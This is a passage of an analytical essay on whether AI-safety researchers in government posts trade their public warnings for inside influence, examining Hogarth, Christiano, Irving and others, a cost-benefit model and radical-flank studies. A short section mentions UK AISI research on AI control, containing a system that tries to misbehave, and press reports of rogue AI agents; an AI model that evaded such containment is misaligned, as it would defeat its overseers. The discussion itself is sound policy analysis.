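If government posts co-opt researchers, their warnings should weaken in office and stay weak afterwards, and they should never find the right moment to use the influence they were saving. Thomson's record fits only part of this. He held back while he was an official, but about two years after leaving he published one of the best-known attacks on the policy he had served. The trap can stop restraining someone who no longer wants to return to government. Co-optation predicts that a researcher's warnings will stay mild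 after she leaves only if she has also adopted the institution's outlook or hopes for another post.

| Person | In office | Later | Fit with co-optation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Dropped extinction and the slowdown | No later statements found | Good so far, but incomplete |
| Paul Christiano | Apparently quiet from about 2024 | Strong warning in 2026, while still an adviser | Partial |
| David Krueger | One mild interview | Stronger demands than before | Poor |
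| Geoffrey Irving | Specific public warnings | Still in office in March 2026 | Poor |
| Jade Leung | Too little in her own words | Still an adviser | Unknown |
| Ben Buchanan | Avoided discussing AGI | Raised it within three months | Poor |
| Dean Ball | Stopped publishing regularly | Attacked the administration's decisions | Poor |

Hogarth is the critics' best example, because his earlier essay made the taskforce look serious about the danger while his own statements became milder. But he also had ordinary reasons to focus on risks his team could test, and without later statements nobody can tell whether the change lasted.

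Christiano's long quiet period fits the theory, but his warning that most people could die does not. A critic could answer that he spoke only when he was entering another powerful institution, and that he directed his criticism at companies. His statement did not mention CAISI, which had stopped publishing its evaluations three months earlier. Thomson would expect him to stay silent about that decision if he privately objected to it, but there is no evidence that he objected.

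Buchanan and Ball held back in office but spoke freely within months of leaving, which is better evidence for temporary restraint than for co-optation.

### Could any silence count as co-optation?

Defenders of the appointees can object that the theory is impossible to disprove. If an official says nothing, critics can say she has fallen into the effectiveness trap, keeping quiet to preserve her influence. If she objects, they can call her a domesticated dissenter like Ball, whose objections made everyone feel better. If she warns the public after leaving, they can say she waited until the warning no longer mattered.

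The complaint is fair against people who infer why someone else is silent, but less fair against Thomson, who knew what he and his colleagues privately believed while they kept quiet. No comparable account has come to light from inside either AI institute. A dated message from an appointee stating that she still favoured a pause but would not say so publicly for fear of losing her access would be much stronger evidence than any amount of public silence.

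Critics could also make the theory testable by deciding in advance what would count against it. The most useful counterexample would be an appointee who publicly opposed a specific decision by her own government while still in office, when she wanted to stay and stood to lose her access. She would have to be as blunt as she was before her appointment and speak early enough for ministers to change course. Such a case would rule out both the trap and the harmless objections of an official dissenter.

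One such person would refute the claim that government posts always co-opt researchers. Refuting the weaker claim that they usually do would require most appointees who disagreed with an important decision to act this way, and outsiders would need to know who had disagreed. None of the seven people in the table is known to have done so. Christiano could still be an example if he thinks CAISI should be publishing its evaluations and says so while still its adviser.

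## What is the case that insiders trade public voice for leverage?

Some people who worry about AI accept that a researcher in government will warn the public less, but argue that she can do more good by changing decisions from inside. If they are right, there should be cases where governments or companies made better decisions because of appointees who kept quiet.

### "At the cost of their public voice"

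A LessWrong commenter defended this trade in September 2026, during the argument over Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board. The commenter thought some sensible people could reasonably take jobs in powerful organisations and give good advice there, even "at the cost of their public voice", while others stayed independent and spoke honestly to the public. The same commenter remembered Christiano going quiet when he joined the government, and thought he had given up his voice years ago and "might as well get involved with OpenAI too".

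The reader who missed being able to look up Christiano's opinions asked in reply whether it wasn't "crazy" that people had to choose between the two roles, and that everyone took this in stride. This reader had also asked an AI search tool for other writers to follow, but none matched Christiano's mix of frequent writing, independence and interest in practical approaches to alignment.

The case for the trade assumes that insiders must keep quiet to have influence and that someone else will give the warnings they don't. The reader's question challenges the first assumption, and the failed search the second. Christiano is not known to have said that he kept quiet in government to gain influence, so the claim that he made this trade is the commenter's interpretation.

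### Irving's case for working in government

Geoffrey Irving has made the fullest argument for leverage of any appointee. He agreed in December 2023 to join UK AISI and started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and starting a non-profit, but would continue to advise the institute.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described what he could do there that he couldn't do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He could work with national security officials, who hold some of the information needed to understand the risks, and he was close to the people who make policy. Foreign governments also listened to him because he represented a government. UK AISI would show them its own research together with work by METR and Apollo, two independent organisations that test AI models. He thought this carried more weight than METR and Apollo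 approaching those governments alone.

Irving said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, although he thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He said the companies already employ so many that one more adds relatively little. He also suggested that researchers overrate their own projects. If one left, her colleagues would partly take over her work, and she could advise a government on a broad range of problems.

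His new non-profit, Resolution, could also benefit if researchers left the companies. It had recently raised $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and was expanding fast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. But he also recommended government jobs, from which he had less to gain.

Irving was comparing government with AI companies, where employees already have reasons to be careful in public. Someone who moves from a company to a government may therefore lose little public voice, while an independent campaigner could lose much more. His argument doesn't show that the campaigner should accept that loss. Irving himself said, when explaining why he had joined the institute, that he saw "immense value in lifting risks and uncertainties into the open" so that governments and society could make informed decisions.

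After leaving his full-time post, he also called for AI development to slow down, which he is not known to have done in office. When 80,000 Hours asked him when it should slow down, he answered "Now", and said a careful analysis would probably lead to a date in the past. He may have held this view back as chief scientist, or come to it later. In 2024 he had already written that safety research needed more time and that governments should help developers coordinate. If he was still advising the institute when he gave the interview, that role did not stop him from calling for a slowdown.

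Irving also thought that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development if they all agreed to. This strengthens the case for working inside, since one meeting with any of them could matter more than an essay with thousands of readers. But elected leaders also respond to voters, so a campaigner may be able to influence them by persuading voters.

### When silence is worth its price

The trade can be written as a comparison between a gain and a cost:

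Gain = increase in the chance of a good decision × importance of the decision

Cost = value of the warnings she doesn't give × share of that value nobody else supplies

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make companies submit new models for testing before release, and a good decision is worth 100 points. The chance of a good decision is 20% without expert advice and 26% if a particular researcher advises from inside the government. Her advice therefore adds 6 points (0.06 × 100). The public warnings she would otherwise have given are worth 10 points, so if nobody else can give them, she does more good outside.

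Now suppose that other researchers can supply 70% of the value of her warnings, but nobody else has the expertise to advise the government. Her silence then loses only 3 points of value, and she does more good inside the government. This holds as long as others can supply more than 40% of the value of her warnings.

It changes back if someone else can do the job. If the next candidate would have raised the chance to 24%, choosing her adds only 2 percentage points.

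| Net value of a silent insider, in points | Nobody else can give her warnings | Others supply 70% of their value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could do the job | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| The next candidate is nearly as good | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Now suppose she doesn't have to choose between speaking and advising. She takes the job and keeps giving all her warnings, which annoys ministers and lowers the chance of a good decision from 26% to 25%. She then gains 5 points and loses nothing, which is better than the 3 points she would get by staying silent. When others can supply 70% of the value, silence is better only if speaking out would push the chance below 23%. To justify her silence, an appointee therefore has to show how much influence she would lose by speaking, not just that her job is useful.

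Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, and an insider caught in the effectiveness trap will tend to choose numbers that favour waiting. The calculation still helps identify who should take a government post. The best candidates have rare knowledge that ministers need and public opinions that many other people share. Christiano only partly fits this description. Hundreds of people could repeat the general warning that AI might cause extinction, but readers had trouble finding anyone to replace his detailed technical judgement.

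How much the public loses from an official's silence can also change over time. By September 2026, newspapers were running front-page stories about rogue AI agents, and the heads of AI companies were talking about slowing down. The public therefore lost less when an official left out the general warning than it would have in 2024.

### Outsiders who make insiders look moderate

Outspoken campaigners might also help insiders directly. In a positive radical flank effect, a movement's radicals make its moderates seem reasonable, which increases support for the moderates. But the radicals could also have a negative effect by giving the whole movement a bad name.

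Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims and methods the researchers varied. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked meat companies' offices, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

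In the first experiment, about animal rights groups, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it was peaceful. The second experiment, about climate groups, used a different scale and found averages of 73.15 and 69.31. Both gaps are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. But radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group averaged 2.99, compared with 3.94 when it was peaceful.

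The experiments don't clearly apply to campaigns for a pause in AI development, because radical tactics produced the effect, and radical aims did not clearly change support for the moderate group. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, has radical aims but rejects violence. It condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" after an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted on its public Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

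In the animal rights experiment, the closest comparison to AI is between participants who read about a peaceful group with radical aims and those who read about one with moderate aims. Average support for a second group was 5.12 among those who read about radical aims and 4.90 among those who read about moderate aims. This gap is nearly as large as the one from radical tactics, but only about half of the experiment's 1,117 participants were in these two conditions, and chance could easily explain the gap.

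Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found mixed results in two further experiments. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent or a mixture of the two. In the British experiment (485 participants), which concerned a university's catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American experiment (455 participants), which concerned fracking, a radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals.

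All four experiments measured the opinions of the public, but a government adviser has to persuade ministers and officials who know her personally. They may not think of her as part of a movement. If they do, they could hold the radicals' behaviour against her, as NIST employees reportedly objected to Christiano because of his association with effective altruism. Simpson and colleagues also accepted that presenting two groups in quick succession may have made a positive effect more likely.

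The outside campaign is still small. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI reported that it had held the largest AI safety protest to date, with 300 participants in London, and that its money would run out in October 2026. The division of labour between insiders and campaigners would work badly if well-known researchers kept taking government posts while the campaigners who were supposed to speak for them ran out of money.

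### What UK AISI gained

Appointees plausibly shaped several of the British institute's achievements. Did each achievement require that particular person, and did it require that person to keep quiet?

By early 2024, the institute was testing advanced models before their release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. In the TIME profile *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving called pressure on the companies "appropriate" and said it had persuaded many to cooperate. The American government also obtained voluntary cooperation under President Biden, so access probably didn't depend on Ian Hogarth or anyone else in Britain. Hogarth's refusal to discuss his negotiations with the companies may have helped, but a negotiator can keep the terms private and still warn about extinction.

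Funding is even harder to attribute to an appointee's silence. UK AISI's budget is now about $80 million a year, according to the ABC News comparison with its American counterpart. But ministers had promised £100 million for the taskforce before they appointed Hogarth, who had just called publicly for a slowdown. The team he built and his more careful language may have helped secure later funding, though there is no direct evidence that the language mattered.

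Irving's influence is easier to see in the research on loss of control. When he was deciding whether to join, the institute mainly tested models for dangerous abilities. He asked what would be left for him to do, and when someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with ideas. Soon after he arrived, the institute started a team on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. He later came to advise most of the institute's research teams.

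The institute also began research on AI control, the study of how to contain a system even if it tries to misbehave. No developer had such protections at the time, so researchers had to simulate defences and attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to monitor their systems in this way, according to *Reflections on AISI*. Irving doesn't claim that the institute's research caused this, and the companies had their own reasons to do it.

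UK AISI and its partners also committed more than £15 million to outside research through the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving wrote on Bluesky that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising. They needed another £13–17 million to fund these, and he used his public account to ask for it.

Irving also influenced an international agreement in his first few days as an official, when colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the May 2024 summit. He had signed the extinction statement a year earlier and had not been in the job long enough to earn anyone's trust by keeping quiet, so his colleagues presumably asked him because of his expertise.

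More recently, the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Irving wrote that the results attracted wide attention in the British government, in other governments and outside government. The institute could not have had the same effect if it had kept its findings secret.

| Gain | Did it need the appointee? | Did it need silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | Probably not one particular person | Private negotiations may have helped, but silence about extinction probably wasn't necessary |
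| Initial £100 million | No | No |
| Later funding | Possibly Hogarth | Unknown |
| Safety cases for loss of control | Probably Irving | No sign that it did |
| Alignment Project | Irving probably helped | No; he appealed for money in public |
| Wording of the Seoul Commitments | It needed an expert, though perhaps not Irving | Very unlikely |
| Attention to the Mythos results | It needed a skilled team | No; it depended on publicity |

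The best case for restraint may be that loss-of-control research survived when ministers renamed the institute in 2025 and emphasised security. If its leaders had spent the previous year demanding a halt to AI development, ministers might have cut the research or replaced the leaders. But staff kept writing publicly about loss of control, so if they had to keep quiet about anything, it was probably a halt rather than the danger. Irving discussed the weaknesses of safety techniques on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution while he was chief scientist.

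Irving thought officials gain more freedom when they produce results. He also wrote that his opportunities to reduce risk in government had seemed to shrink after 2024 but had recently expanded enormously. He did not attribute either change to public restraint.

### What the American centre lost

The American centre has gained much less from its appointees' restraint. It receives only $10 million a year, although the leading AI companies are mostly American. In July 2026 the White House left it out of the Gold Eagle cybersecurity programme, though its parent department was taking part. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations and twice lost its director within a few months.

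In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from offering its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks over national security concerns, according to NDTV. The block ended when the Commerce Secretary decided that the company had dealt with those concerns. An insider would hope to influence this kind of decision, but there is no public evidence that Christiano or the centre influenced this one.

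Christiano's quiet years in government therefore didn't keep the centre well funded or close to important decisions. His defenders could reply that the centre might have done worse without him. It survived a change of president and kept testing models, and an experienced adviser may have improved those tests without anyone outside knowing.

His leverage in government probably shrank when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, because his recusal covers all of the centre's model evaluations, the work that first brought him to the centre. In return, Axios reported, he got a seat on the foundation's safety and security committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, a formal power that an adviser at CAISI doesn't have. Some readers of his announcement doubted that the company would obey such an order.

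Irving spoke more openly about AI risks in office than Christiano did, and his institute achieved more. One might have expected the reverse if silence reliably led to influence. But a well-funded institute with political support can more easily tolerate an outspoken chief scientist, so the institute's strength may have made his openness possible. With only two people in such different institutions, the comparison can't show whether speaking out helped or harmed either of them.

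### How outsiders could check the trade

Irving wrote that much of UK AISI's influence was behind the scenes, adding "I assure you it is happening". He was in a good position to know, and some of the examples he gave are public. But an insider who had achieved nothing could give the same assurance and might believe it. She would remember that a minister followed her advice after a meeting, but wouldn't know whether he had already decided to do so.

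When Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". People could judge appointees who give up their public voice by the same standard.

An appointee could publish the conditions under which she would resign, such as "I will leave if the institute goes six months without publishing a safety evaluation, and I will say that this is why." A promise to leave "if ministers make unacceptable compromises" would be too vague to test, because she could keep changing her mind about what is acceptable. One reader of Christiano's statement trusted him to leave OpenAI and explain why if he came to think he should, but that trust was based on his character and not on any stated condition. But ministers may refuse to appoint someone who arrives with an ultimatum.

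Governments could also publish dissents, as many courts do, to show which advisers opposed a decision and why. If the reasons were secret, the government could publish only the number of dissents and their general subject. Outsiders would then at least know that an official's public silence had not meant agreement.

An appointee would need a record of what ministers had planned before she advised them to show that she had changed a decision. Reviewers with security clearance could compare drafts from before and after her advice, question the other people involved and publish their conclusions. Officials' memories would still be unreliable, but the reviewers would have more evidence than the appointee's own account.

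She could also prove that she had not invented her advice afterwards. She would write a dated note and publish a short digital fingerprint computed from its text. Finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so once the note was no longer secret, she could release it and anyone could check that it matched. She would have to promise to release every note, because otherwise she could publish only the ones that turned out to be right. She would also need permission, since the notes would contain official information.

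British government records normally become public after about 20 years, which is too late to help anyone judge this trade if superintelligence is only two or three years away, as Irving thinks possible. Appointees could help people judge it sooner by stating what would make them resign, which they can do without revealing secrets. Christiano, for example, could say now whether he would stay in his advisory post at the American centre if it never resumed publishing its evaluations.
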